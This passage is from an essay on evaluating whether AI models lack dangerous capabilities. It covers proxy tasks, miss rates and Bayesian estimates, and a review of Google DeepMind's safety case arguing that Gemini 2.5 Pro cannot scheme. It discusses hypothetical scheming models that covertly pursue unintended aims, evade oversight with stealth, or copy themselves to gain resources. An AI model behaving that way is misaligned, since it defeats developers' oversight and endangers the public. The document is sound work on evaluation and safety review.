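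An evaluator makes a similar mistake by reasoning that a model able to do the threat task could do the proxy "with the right prompt", and then testing the model on the proxy with an ordinary prompt. If the conversion uses the best prompt that exists, the model must also fail with that prompt, and nobody knows how to test that. The evaluator should write the conversion with a prompt they have.

### The dispute over provable security

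Cryptographers have argued for two decades about how useful reductions are in practice. Koblitz and Menezes started the dispute with *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), which argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to the security of real systems. The journal that published it added an *Editor's Note* (2007) that described it as a position paper and reported that some researchers thought it unsuitable for the journal.

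Koblitz and Menezes complain, among other things, about loose reductions. The Blum-Blum-Shub generator produces random-looking bits by repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after division by a large number n. A theorem about what happens as n grows led some people to conclude that, with an n of 768 bits, they could safely take nine bits from each squaring. When Koblitz and Menezes put 768 into the best available formulas, one formula guaranteed security only against attackers who use a negative amount of time. That guarantee is empty, just as an upper bound of 160% on a success rate rules nothing out.

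They also complain that proofs leave out real attacks. When two Bluetooth devices pair, they exchange points on a curve, each with x and y coordinates, and use them to compute a shared key. Each device then displays a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this was secure. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed how to attack it. An attacker between the devices replaces each y coordinate with zero. The numbers still match, because the devices compute them from the x coordinates alone, and a quarter of the time both devices end up with a key of zero, which the attacker knows. Lindell's proof covered a slightly different system from the one in people's phones. In his version, the devices computed the numbers from both coordinates, so the owner would almost certainly have seen that the numbers differed.

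In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) replies to an online version of the 2007 article. He argues that rigour matters more in cryptography than elsewhere, because attackers deliberately do what the designer did not expect. When a system with a security proof fails, he usually blames the definition of security. One definition calls encryption secure if nobody can recover the whole message. A scheme that encrypts only the second half of each message meets this definition, even though anyone can read the first half. Similarly, an evaluator who defines the threat as writing complete instructions for a bioweapon would miss the danger from a model that supplies only the steps a particular terrorist lacks.

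Goldreich also rejects inferring one problem's difficulty from that of a "related" problem. Experts believe no fast method exists for factoring large whole numbers, yet computers factor polynomials quickly. The same objection applies to evaluators who defend a proxy on the grounds that it resembles the threat task.

The quarrel grew when Koblitz published his criticism, *The uneasy relationship between mathematics and cryptography*, in the *Notices of the AMS*, a magazine for mathematicians. Boaz Barak's *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS* conceded that cryptographers had sometimes modelled attacks badly and that some systems with proofs were insecure as a result. He blamed the difficulty of the subject, not the use of proofs. He suggested asking what exactly a proof proves, whether there is reason to believe the "if" when it proves an "if–then" statement, and whether the proof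 is correct. The Bluetooth proof fails on the first question because it was about another protocol.

Damgård defends even loose reductions. An older standard for encrypting messages with RSA, a widely used system, was broken by an attack that exploited a flaw in the standard's design without solving the mathematical problem behind RSA. Damgård points out that a reduction from the RSA problem to breaking the standard, however loose, would have ruled out every efficient attack of this kind, though it would not have established how long the keys needed to be.

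A loose reduction would also help evaluators, since it would show that no model can do the threat task without some ability at the proxy. It would help them less than it helps cryptographers, who can make up for a loose proof by using longer keys. Evaluators can only run more tests and try to reduce L and d. The Bluetooth case is a more serious warning, because a real company's network differs from a practice network far more than the real protocol differed from Lindell's version.

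Even a failed attempt at a reduction can be useful. Koblitz and Menezes grant that the obstacle that stops a designer may point to a possible attack. Suppose an evaluator tried to show how any system that can break into a water company could be used to solve the discovery exercises. The evaluator would get stuck on attacks that use published flaws, and so would notice, before testing any model, that the exercises miss such attacks.

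## How far a failure should lower the estimate of capability

Attackers can use published flaws, which is an exception to claim 1. Most proxies probably have some exception, but they may still be useful. If nearly every system able to do the threat task would pass the proxy task, a failure makes the dangerous capability much less likely, and evaluators can work out how much less.

A *precursor* is a skill or step that the threat task requires. Evaluators can rarely show that a skill or step is strictly required, but they may be able to find a *near-necessary precursor*, which almost every system able to do the threat task would have, and state the small chance of exceptions. They need the *miss rate*, the chance that a system able to do the threat task fails the proxy for any reason, including a badly run test.

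### From the miss rate to an estimate

Suppose that before the test, an evaluator thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being able to do the threat task. Suppose also that the miss rate is 5%, and that 60% of models that can't do the threat task fail the proxy. These numbers are illustrative, as are the inputs to the other worked examples here unless a source is named.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 can do the threat task, and 5 of those fail the proxy. The other 900 can't do the threat task, and 540 of those fail the proxy. So if the new model fails, the evaluator's estimate that it can do the threat task should fall from 10% to 5 out of 545, or about 0.9%. Of the 455 models that pass, 95 can do the threat task, so if the new model passes, the estimate should rise to 95 out of 455, or about 21%.

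This calculation is Bayes' rule. If b is the estimate before the test, m is the miss rate and f is the failure rate among incapable models, then the estimate after a failure is

bm / (bm + (1 − b)f).

If the miss rate is 30% instead of 5%, the estimate falls only to 30/570, or about 5.3%, which is more than half of the starting estimate.

Before the test, the odds that the model was dangerous were 1 to 9. A failure divides those odds by f/m, which is 12 when the miss rate is 5% and 2 when it is 30%. This divisor doesn't depend on b, so people with different initial estimates can all use it. Someone who started at 30% would end at about 3.4% after a failure on the proxy with the 5% miss rate.

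Experts may also find m and f easier to judge than the final estimate. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building and checking safety arguments, says that it is often easier to judge how likely an observation would be if a claim were true than how likely the claim is given the observation.

The failure rate among incapable models (f) matters as much as the miss rate (m). If the two are equal, a failure is no evidence that the capability is absent, however small m is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the same result for tests that try to make a model produce harmful output. In one example, a test succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so an attempt that produces no harmful output divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 9. If the test also succeeded against 85% of safe models, such an attempt would divide the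 odds by only 1.5.

Evaluators should report the remaining chance that the model has the capability, because other summaries can hide it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes several measures of how strongly evidence supports a claim. One uses the ratio of confidence after the evidence to confidence before. With the 5% miss rate, confidence that the model lacks the capability rises from 90% to 99.1%, a ratio of 1.10. With the 30% miss rate, it rises to 94.7%, a ratio of 1.05. The ratios are similar, but the remaining chance that the model has the capability is 0.9% in the first case and 5.3% in the second, nearly six times as high.

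### Three causes of misses

A model that can do the threat task might fail the proxy because it has an *alternative route*, a way of doing the threat task without the skill the proxy tests, such as the published flaw. The proxy might also have *extraneous difficulty*, difficulty that the threat task lacks, such as a question about an irrelevant gene. Or the evaluators might not have elicited the model's best performance.

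Suppose each of the three causes makes 5% of capable models fail, and the causes are independent. A capable model then passes only if none of them makes it fail, which happens about 86% of the time (0.95³). The miss rate is therefore about 14%, and a failure lowers the estimate only to about 2.6%, almost three times the figure for a single cause.

Evaluators can get a cautious answer without assuming the causes are independent. However much the causes overlap, the total miss rate can't exceed the sum of the three rates, which is 15%. An evaluator who can defend a limit for each cause can add the limits to get a limit on the total.

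Even perfect elicitation would remove only the third cause of misses, so the miss rate would still be about 10% and the estimate after a failure about 1.8%. To lower them further, the evaluators would have to choose a better proxy.

Poor elicitation makes both capable and incapable models fail more often, but it has a much larger effect on the failure rate of capable ones. Suppose a software fault makes one test in ten fail, regardless of the model. For the original proxy, the fault raises f only from 60% to 64%, but it raises m from 5% to 14.5%. The estimate after a failure rises from 0.9% to about 2.5%.

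Barnett and Thiergart argue that failing an evaluation is not, on its own, strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. In the terms used here, they think the miss rate is large because evaluators often fail to elicit the skill. If evaluators missed the skill in half of all capable models, a failure would lower the estimate only from 10% to 8.5%, and they would be right. Their example of GPT-4 Turbo and the buffer overflows shows that such misses happen, but not how often they happen when evaluators have already tried hard to prevent them.

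### How far below the threat to place the proxy

Evaluators can usually choose among proxies of different difficulty. To test whether a model could attack a power company, they might ask it to explain what a buffer overflow is, to exploit one in a practice program, or to find and exploit a new one in well-defended software. The table gives illustrative numbers for three such proxies, again starting from an estimate of 10%.

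| Proxy | Miss rate | Incapable models that fail | Chance that a new model fails | Estimate after a failure | Estimate after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 0.5% | 10% | 9% | 0.6% | 11% |
| Middling | 5% | 60% | 55% | 0.9% | 21% |
| Hard | 30% | 95% | 89% | 3.4% | 61% |

Failing the very easy proxy is the strongest evidence of inability, but most models pass it, and a pass barely changes the evaluators' estimate. Many models fail the hard proxy, but each failure is weaker evidence of inability.

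The best choice of proxy depends on how low the estimate has to go. If the developer needs it below 1%, a failure on the hard proxy is not enough. A failure on either of the other two is, and models fail the middling proxy six times as often as the easy one. So evaluators should use the hardest proxy on which a failure would still bring the estimate below the required level. Lowering the pass mark on a suite has the same effect as choosing an easier proxy, because fewer models fail, whether or not they have the capability.

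The right choice changes as models improve, because failing an old test can become weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability. Suppose that two years later the evaluator starts from an estimate of 30%, and only 20% of incapable models still fail the middling proxy. If the miss rate is still 5%, a failure now lowers the estimate to about 9.7%, ten times the earlier figure. This is partly because the evaluator started from a higher estimate, and partly because most incapable models now pass, so a larger share of the failures comes from capable models that failed by accident.

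The hard proxy doesn't rescue the evaluator. If 80% of incapable models still fail it, a failure leaves the estimate at about 14%.

Developers have another reason to prefer an easy proxy. If a model lacks even a distant precursor to the dangerous capability, they may hope that its successor won't be dangerous either, which would give them time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart think this hope has little support. The gap between the two capabilities may be smaller than the developers expect, and both may appear at once if the same improvement produces them. The calculations above apply only to the model that took the test, so the developer needs a separate forecast for the next one.

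### Several failed proxies

If misses on two proxies are independent, the miss rates multiply, so with a 5% miss rate on each, one capable model in 400 would fail both. If the failures of incapable models are independent too, each failure divides the odds of capability by 12, and two failures lower the estimate from 10% to about 0.08%.

A second failure may not lower the estimate any further if it has the same cause as the first. Suppose evaluators write two quizzes about the same laboratory technique, and every model that fails one also fails the other. A model that doesn't know the technique but can make the weapon another way will fail both. The estimate therefore stays at 0.9% after the second failure.

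A fault in the test set-up can weaken this evidence even more. Suppose that 4% of the time a fault makes the model fail every proxy, whatever it can do, and that all other failures are independent. The miss rate on each proxy is still 5%, and 60% of incapable models still fail each one.

| Proxies failed, out of the same number tried | Estimate if all failures are independent | Estimate with the shared fault |
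|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 0.08% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.006% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 1 in 557 billion | 9% |

When the evaluator allows for the fault, ten failures bring the estimate of capability almost back to 10%. Incapable models usually pass at least one of ten proxies, so a model that fails all ten has most likely run into the fault, and failures caused by a fault are not evidence about what the model can do. If an otherwise strong model fails every proxy, the evaluator should check the software before writing the safety case.

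A model can also fail one proxy and pass another. If every dangerous system had to pass both, a single failure would rule out the dangerous capability regardless of the other result. When the proxies test near-necessary precursors, the pass still affects the estimate. A model that fails one of two independent proxies and passes the other has an estimated probability of about 2.2% of having the dangerous capability. Developers should therefore report passes along with failures.

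Google DeepMind's safety case relied partly on eleven tests of situational awareness, meaning what a model knows about its own circumstances and how it uses that knowledge. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found that nine of the eleven followed one pattern, in which the model has to realise that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. A model might fail all nine for the same reason, such as giving up easily or handling tools badly. The reviewers declined to count the tests as eleven independent pieces of evidence.

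Multiplying the estimated chances of passing each part of a task can give a very low estimate for the whole task from few runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a 2024 evaluation in which two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, attempted a task called "Implement paper". The evaluators divided it into four milestones and ran each model ten times from a prepared state at the start of each milestone. Every run failed. For the chance of completing the whole task in one attempt, they reported a 97.5% credible interval with an upper end of 1 in 2,700. A credible interval is a range that should contain the true value with the stated probability, given the evaluators' starting assumptions. By a similar calculation, forty failed attempts at the whole task would give an upper end of about 9%.

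The smaller number depends on the assumption that every successful run must pass all four milestones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* warns that there may be other routes to the goal and that the outcomes of different attempts may share a hidden cause. It also cites evidence that milestone-based estimates can understate how often models complete whole tasks.

By Barrett and colleagues' formula, a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone, but expected given both the first piece and the claim. This favours proxy tasks that a capable model would fail for different reasons. For example, a written quiz and a practice attack run on separate software are a better pair than two quizzes by the same author.

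### What counts as a clear failure

The miss rate depends on what the evaluators count as failing. They should define failure before the test, because a definition chosen afterwards can make almost any score count as one.

When the test is a single exercise that a model either solves or doesn't, evaluators first need enough runs. After n failed runs, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n with 95% confidence, provided that n is at least about 30. This rule gives the earlier limit of 3% after 100 failed runs. After ten failed runs, the limit is 26%. Kaur calculates that a test needs 299 attempts without a success to exclude a rate of 1%.

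The number of failed runs needed depends on how often a capable system would solve the exercise. If it would succeed half the time, it would fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time, so five runs may be enough. If it would succeed on only 2% of attempts, evaluators need 149 failed runs to bring the chance of such a streak below 5%. This is another reason to use proxies that are much easier than the threatening task, because a capable system should pass them on most attempts.

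When the proxy is a stage of the attack itself and evaluators want to limit the attacker's chance of getting through it, they have to allow for the attacker's attempts as well as their own. Suppose an attacker can try 100 times and the evaluators want to keep the chance of at least one success below 5%. The success rate per attempt must be below about 0.05%, and showing this with 95% confidence takes more than 5,800 runs, all of them failures. At these thresholds, the evaluators need about 58 times as many runs as the attacker has attempts.

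These calculations assume that runs are independent and equally likely to succeed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which discusses repeated attempts to get past a model's safeguards, notes that near-copies of one prompt give a different success curve from prompts that vary independently or adapt to earlier replies. It recommends choosing the numbers of attempts before testing and reporting the results for each. Success rates also differ between questions. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) predicts the chance of at least one success in several attempts by fitting a distribution of success rates across questions rather than using one average rate.

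Each run also has to be long enough. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compares two models on cyber security exercises. When Model E failed, it had usually reached its limit on tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Model F usually stopped long before the limit. Raising the limit substantially made almost no difference to Model E's results on a set of exercises called Cybench, which makes its failures there more convincing. Before giving Model F's failures the same weight, evaluators would have to find out whether it would succeed if they made it continue.

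#### Scores that fall below a pass mark

In the earlier suite of 40 exercises, apprentices usually solve 20 and a model solves 15. If the 40 exercises are a sample of the many that evaluators could have set, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 24% and 53%. That range includes the apprentices' 50%, so the model hasn't clearly failed.

The apprentices' average is also the wrong threshold, because about half of them score below it. Suppose one apprentice in twenty solves fewer than 14 exercises, or 35%. The model would have to solve 8 exercises or fewer for the top of its range to fall below 35%. With that threshold, the suite's miss rate would be small, at least for models whose skills resemble the apprentices'.

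A wide margin also guards against abilities that a model gains after the test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that barely fails every component of a dangerous task might reach the required level by learning from material in its prompt. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds so that the model would still fall short of what an attack needs if attackers later got somewhat better performance from it than the evaluators did.

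### Published attempts at probabilities

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as either established or not. They suggest that developers could assign a probability to each claim and carry the probabilities through the argument. But they define the overall level of acceptable risk in words, because tying evaluation results to a numerical threshold would suggest more precision than anyone can currently achieve.

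Barrett and colleagues tried the calculation on that template. They first prompted 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to estimate probabilities for eight objections that Goemans and colleagues had listed. The copies played 40 kinds of expert, such as macroeconomists and policy analysts, and could revise their answers over up to five rounds after seeing a summary of the others' answers. The panel's estimates were 68% that combined scores miss real capabilities, 73% that attackers' private training data undermine the evaluation, and only 19% that a scheming model could get past fine-tuning.

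None of these figures measures how often a dangerous model would fall below the mark (the miss rate), even if combined scores do miss some real capabilities. Barrett and colleagues also expect further work on a safety case to remove or weaken most of the objections. The panel's probabilities matched outcomes better than those of forecasters on the website Metaculus on 100 questions about general events, but that is a weak check on its judgement of AI evaluations. Ten repeats of the procedure gave similar answers, but this shows little because copies of one model share its errors.

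Next, Barrett and colleagues worked through a small part of the template, about detecting a new kind of attack and taking the AI system offline within seven days. That part has seven components, and the conclusion needs all of them, so 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. The standard inability argument from Clymer and colleagues has five claims. By the same arithmetic, if the claims are independent, each needs about 99% confidence for the whole argument to reach 95%.

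That figure measures confidence in the argument, not confidence that the model is safe. A model may lack the dangerous capability even if the proxy was bad and the argument fails. In the first example above, the evaluator was 90% sure that the model lacked the capability before running any test. Bayes' rule includes this prior confidence, but multiplying the components leaves it out.

Human experts also have trouble with such numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) asked experts what success on benchmark tasks would imply for factors in real cyber attacks. Experts generally estimated more uplift for harder tasks, but one gave the same estimate for every task linked to a factor. Another gave an estimate that was only a third of the baseline they were supposed to start from. The paper attributes some of this difficulty to uncertainty about what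 solving advanced benchmark tasks means for real attacks.

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case compared how likely the results would be if each claim were true and if it were false, which is the comparison between f and m. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably act with the stealth of the most skilled humans on the company's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in actual use. They gave these judgments in words and published no point estimates, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two reviewers who made the comparison found the process valuable but its outputs not directly useful.

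A developer can still use the arithmetic without knowing the miss rate, by working backwards from the estimate the decision requires. If the estimate has to fall from 10% to 1%, and 60% of incapable models fail the proxy, the miss rate can be at most about 5.5%. Reviewers can then reject the case if they think alternative routes alone would cause 10% of dangerous models to fail the proxy.

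## How evaluators argue that a proxy is easier

To argue that the miss rate is below a limit such as 5.5%, evaluators need a reason to expect that nearly every system that can do the threat task will also pass the proxy. They offer five kinds of reason.

| Reason | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The proxy is a step in the threat task | Necessity, if every way of doing the threat task includes the step |
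| The proxy is the threat task with help added or obstacles removed | Necessity, if the change never makes the task harder for a capable system |
| Experts judge the proxy easier | As much as the experts' own reasons show |
| People succeed at the proxy more often | At most a correlation among people |
| Results on the proxy predict results on other tasks | A correlation among the cases studied |

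### Steps and easier versions

One strategy in Clymer and colleagues' table of strategies and proxies is for AI systems to earn money on the internet and copy themselves until they have large resources. The proxy for this plan is the step of setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. A system would need an account to earn money there, but it could earn money elsewhere, so failing to open one doesn't show that it can't gain large resources. Evaluators who use a step as a proxy have to show that every workable plan includes it.

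Barnett and Thiergart give an example in which the step is harder to avoid. A model will probably be able to do basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they think nobody can yet rigorously justify such assumptions, because researchers have no good way to determine which abilities a model will acquire first. An inability argument about a finished model requires only that a model able to write the back door can also program, whichever ability came first. However, every leading model can program, so a test of basic programming would not rule out the back-door ability in any of them.

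Adding help is often a better basis for arguing that a proxy is easier, because an AI that can do a task alone can usually do it with help too, by ignoring the help. In another row of the table, the danger is that AI systems break into a developer's servers to steal a more powerful model. In the proxy, the AI is given a list of relevant information and has to find weaknesses in how a computer system checks users' identities. A real intruder would have to gather that information first.

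This argument holds only if the help doesn't hinder the model and no other part of the task gets harder. A long list of hints might distract a model, or lead it to try the evaluator's method when its own would have worked. Removing an obstacle can also remove something useful. A practice network with no security staff is easier to attack than a company whose staff watch for intruders, but if the practice network also has no internet connection, the model loses manuals and tools that a real attacker would have. Evaluators then can't say which task is easier.

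Evaluators can also give a model help that attackers don't have. Barnett and Thiergart suggest testing versions without safety training, and fine-tuning them, while the public can use the model only through a monitored service. A failure under those conditions is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability. Evaluators lose this advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights.

Clymer and colleagues use easier versions of a task to show a *margin of safety*, meaning that a model is far from having the dangerous capability. Their figure shows cyber tasks of increasing difficulty, up to an attack that an AI system carries out alone in the real world. If a model can do nothing harder than the second task, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that task and the attack. They want a large margin because better scaffolding may improve the model after release. They think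 GPT-2, an early and weak language model, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they don't expect inability arguments to work for systems that can do half of all cognitive work.

If each task is the next, harder task with help added, a model that can't do one task can't do any of the harder ones. This ranks the tasks by difficulty but doesn't show how much harder each one is than the last. An evaluator could add five more tasks between the hardest one the model can do and the attack, and the model would look further from being able to carry out the attack even though it hadn't changed. Evaluators also need a forecast to estimate how much a model must improve before it becomes dangerous.

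### What experts can add

An expert who calls a proxy easier may mean only that she finds it easier. Evaluators learn more by asking her how somebody could do the threat task without being able to do the proxy. If the proxy is obtaining a password, for example, an engineer who has worked for several power companies might know whether an intruder could reach the control equipment without one. Her answer is evidence about the steps in the attack, and a reviewer can check it against other companies.

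Experts' judgments are less reliable for some attackers and for unfamiliar methods. Barnett and Thiergart point out that information about what the most capable states can do is classified. They also suggest that a language model trained on genetic data might spot biological threats that humans miss. An expert's failure to think of another route is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about a person.

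### Success rates and predictions

Suppose 90 people out of 100 can do the proxy and 10 can do the threat task. The proxy is easier for the group, but the ten people who can't do it may be the same ten who can do the threat task. To rule this out, evaluators would have to give both tasks to the same people, which they can't do if the threat task is making a weapon. Even if they could, the result would be about people, and ARC-AGI-3 showed that such results carry over poorly to models.

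The argument from prediction has a similar limit. Evaluators could support it with the similarity index from *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. Experts would score each task on 18 features, including its complexity, the knowledge of biology it requires, the tools it needs and how easily others could detect it. If aₖ and bₖ are the scores of the two tasks on feature k, and wₖ is the weight of that feature, the index is

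S = Σ wₖaₖbₖ / (Σ wₖaₖ × Σ wₖbₖ).

Swapping the two tasks leaves S unchanged, so the index cannot show which is easier. It also doesn't measure how demanding a task is overall. Halving every score of one task halves both the top and bottom of the fraction, so S stays the same. By this index, the threat task is therefore as similar to itself as it is to a task that requires half as much of everything.

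The paper then converts S into the probability that the proxy is "valid". In its worked example, the proxy is to design a way of making a harmless protein from mail-order materials, and the target is a plan for acquiring biological materials that have both peaceful and harmful uses. S is 0.78, and the formula

1 / (1 + e^−(0.75 + 1.59S))

gives a probability of 88%. The numbers 0.75 and 1.59 are assumptions chosen for illustration. With the same numbers, a proxy with an index of zero would still have a 68% chance of being valid. The paper presents all this as an example and says that researchers would have to estimate the values from data.

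Even with better data, the index would not be evidence of necessity, because "valid" here means a correlation of at least 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target. A correlation of 0.25 is an R² of about 0.06, well below the R² of 0.25 that the paper's main text suggests. The appendix also calculates the correlation across pairs of tasks, not across systems.

Predictions are still useful for deciding what to test. The same paper proposes forecasting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running trials on people as spot checks and whenever the forecast exceeds a threshold. A forecast that is too low could exempt a dangerous model from a trial, but the spot checks might reveal the mistake.

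### Starting from the hardest feasible test

Evaluators often argue about whether a proxy is easier than a threat nobody has described precisely. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, criticises AI companies' policies for this vagueness. The companies promise safeguards if a model reaches a dangerous capability, but they describe the capability in phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance". Poor scores on easy tests were reassuring for weak models, because those models were far from the danger on almost any reading of the phrase. As models improve, easy tests no longer provide that reassurance, and evaluators can't tell from the vague wording what a harder test should contain.

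Karnofsky proposes that evaluators first describe a *limit evaluation*, the hardest test of the dangerous capability that they could in principle run and use within a year or so. For biological or chemical weapons, it might test whether a model can guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making such a weapon. Such a test would be slow and expensive. Evaluators could then design cheaper tests, provided they can argue that a model must be able to pass each one to do well on the limit evaluation.

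The claim that the cheap test is easier than the threat task now has two parts:

1. Any system that would pass the limit evaluation would also pass the cheap test.
2. Any system able to do the threat task would pass the limit evaluation.

Both tasks in claim 1 are safe, so evaluators can test it by giving both to the same systems and looking for one that passes the limit evaluation but fails the cheap test. Until a model passes the limit evaluation, they can look for counterexamples only among people, or people working with models. Claim 2 still cannot be tested, but it compares two long, similar tasks, whereas the original claim might have compared a multiple-choice quiz with making a weapon.

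Karnofsky's phrase "as difficult as" makes claim 2 weaker, because two tasks can be equally difficult and still require different skills. If the safe task includes a technique that building the weapon doesn't require, a dangerous model might fail it. The claim is much stronger if the safe task has the same stages as building the weapon but uses harmless materials.

Testing claim 1 doesn't give the miss rate directly, either. Suppose 100 systems pass the limit evaluation, but only 10 of them can do the threat task. If 4 of the 100 fail the proxy test, the miss rate could be as high as 40%, rather than 4%, because all 4 failures might be among those 10. The evaluators need to find out why the four systems failed.

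A model that passes a limit evaluation may still lack the dangerous capability, because success in a controlled test doesn't guarantee success outside it. But evaluators would have no practical way to find out. Karnofsky argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and adopt safeguards, even costly ones.

### Google DeepMind's case against scheming

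Google DeepMind made its inability case in 2025, for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The danger was *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The argument has two branches:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities, because it does poorly on proxy tasks.

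*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* questions both branches. For the first, DeepMind cited two sources as evidence of "expert consensus" that situational awareness is necessary. The reviewers found that one source supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some awareness but doesn't specify how much, and that the other also discusses AI failures that require no situational awareness.

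For stealth, DeepMind relied on an analogy with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill to do so. The reviewers called this an intuitive analogy and found none of the threat modelling or examples that DeepMind's diagram lists as evidence.

The reviewers offered two counterexamples in which ordinary controls failed without anyone needing to hide anything. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe economic harm, but the CrowdStrike losses were above it.

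Even the CrowdStrike case is mainly evidence against DeepMind's headline claim that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned. The body of the paper makes a narrower claim about harm through scheming, and an accident is weak evidence about whether a scheming model would need stealth.

The reviewers' objections to the second branch concern the proxies. They counted DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness as only about three distinct tests, which did not directly cover all the parts of situational awareness that DeepMind had listed. They thought that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the claim of inability, and that two others gave weak evidence against it. One of those two measured persuasion more than stealth. The reviewers concluded that the awareness tests, like the stealth tests, gave only weak support for the claim about actual use.

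The comparison with humans was also unreliable. DeepMind had tested few people, and their scores were noisy. The small sample is a serious problem for a claim about the *most skilled* humans, because it may not include anyone close to that level. DeepMind had acknowledged the problem in its paper, advising readers to take the human scores "with a pinch of salt".

The reviewers' structural objection also applies to the two exercise suites in the template from Goemans and colleagues. DeepMind's argument treats a lack of either ability as enough for safety. The reviewers thought a model with only one of the two abilities could still cause severe harm, for example if its users supplied information it could not have worked out itself, so they recommended that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both.

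DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. Its original case had already listed several of these weaknesses, including that its tests might be too hard or too specific. DeepMind called them important but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers replied that DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable. They were right to object, because a dangerous model could fail tests that are too hard.

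The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a release decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. They said its gaps reflected the state of the field and praised it as unusually explicit. They could make most of their objections only because DeepMind had written its argument down.

### Choosing tests that the model fails

Developers usually write the safety cases for their own models, and a release is easier to justify when the model fails the proxy task. The commercial pressure that Goemans and colleagues warned about can therefore bias the choice of tasks even if nobody deliberately picks a bad proxy.

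Suppose a developer tries ten independent proxies, each with a miss rate of 5% and a failure rate of 60% among incapable models, and builds its safety case on one that the model failed. A dangerous model would fail at least one of the ten about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and an incapable model almost always would. If an evaluator thought before the tests that the model had a 10% chance of being dangerous, learning that it failed at least one proxy would lower that estimate only to about 4.3%. A reader who knew of only one proxy would calculate 0.9%.

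Developers can prevent this by committing to a list of proxies before testing and by publishing every result. They may still choose proxies they expect the model to fail, so someone with different incentives should examine the list. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review a "risk case" alongside the safety case, as if the system were on trial. Those arguing the risk case would look for relevant tasks that the model passes and for routes that the proxies miss. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) likewise says that independent assessment is warranted when an institution's incentives threaten credible review.

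The team that reviewed DeepMind's case set out to show the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the confirmation bias of the people who built the case. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months. A company rushing to release a model may not want to wait that long, and the team left open whether a faster review is possible.

### Saying why a result implies safety

Reviewers can't examine a developer's reasoning if the developer doesn't give it. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, complains that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually published scores without explaining why the scores indicated safety. OpenAI reported four biology tests for its model o3. It described one as saturated, and o3 matched or beat the human experts on the other three. OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully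 helping novices create known biological threats, but it didn't explain how it knew that they couldn't already do so.

OpenAI said that its models did not do well enough on professional-level capture-the-flag exercises in cyber security to indicate danger, but it didn't say what score would. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of the exercises. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests on biological and other weapons, with no human scores for comparison.

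Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but this doesn't show that Sonnet 4 is safe, because Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said it no longer considered a test called LAB-Bench a valid rule-out test. With Claude 4, it reported that its models were below the LAB-Bench threshold and did not repeat the warning. It did give a reason for using one set of cyber exercises, which was that success on them was probably a minimum requirement for meaningful help with cyber operations.

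One reader replied to Stein-Perlman that very high thresholds may be reasonable, because current tests don't require the long memory and continuous learning that real work does. This could explain why a model that beats experts on a test isn't necessarily dangerous, but the high score still isn't evidence of safety. The company would need a harder test that the model fails, or a different argument.

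Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify each one and submit them to outside experts. These assumptions would include the claims that the proxy is necessary, that the evaluators considered every relevant threat and that they elicited the model's abilities well enough. Developers could keep details private if publishing them would alert attackers to new methods. If the experts found the justifications inadequate, regulators could stop development. For high-risk systems, each assumption would have to hold with very high probability.

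This rule would be severe because Barnett and Thiergart also think that developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions. A developer might reasonably object to stopping work on those grounds, but would have less reason to object to writing the assumptions down. Stein-Perlman thinks that should be easy compared with improving elicitation or holding companies to account.

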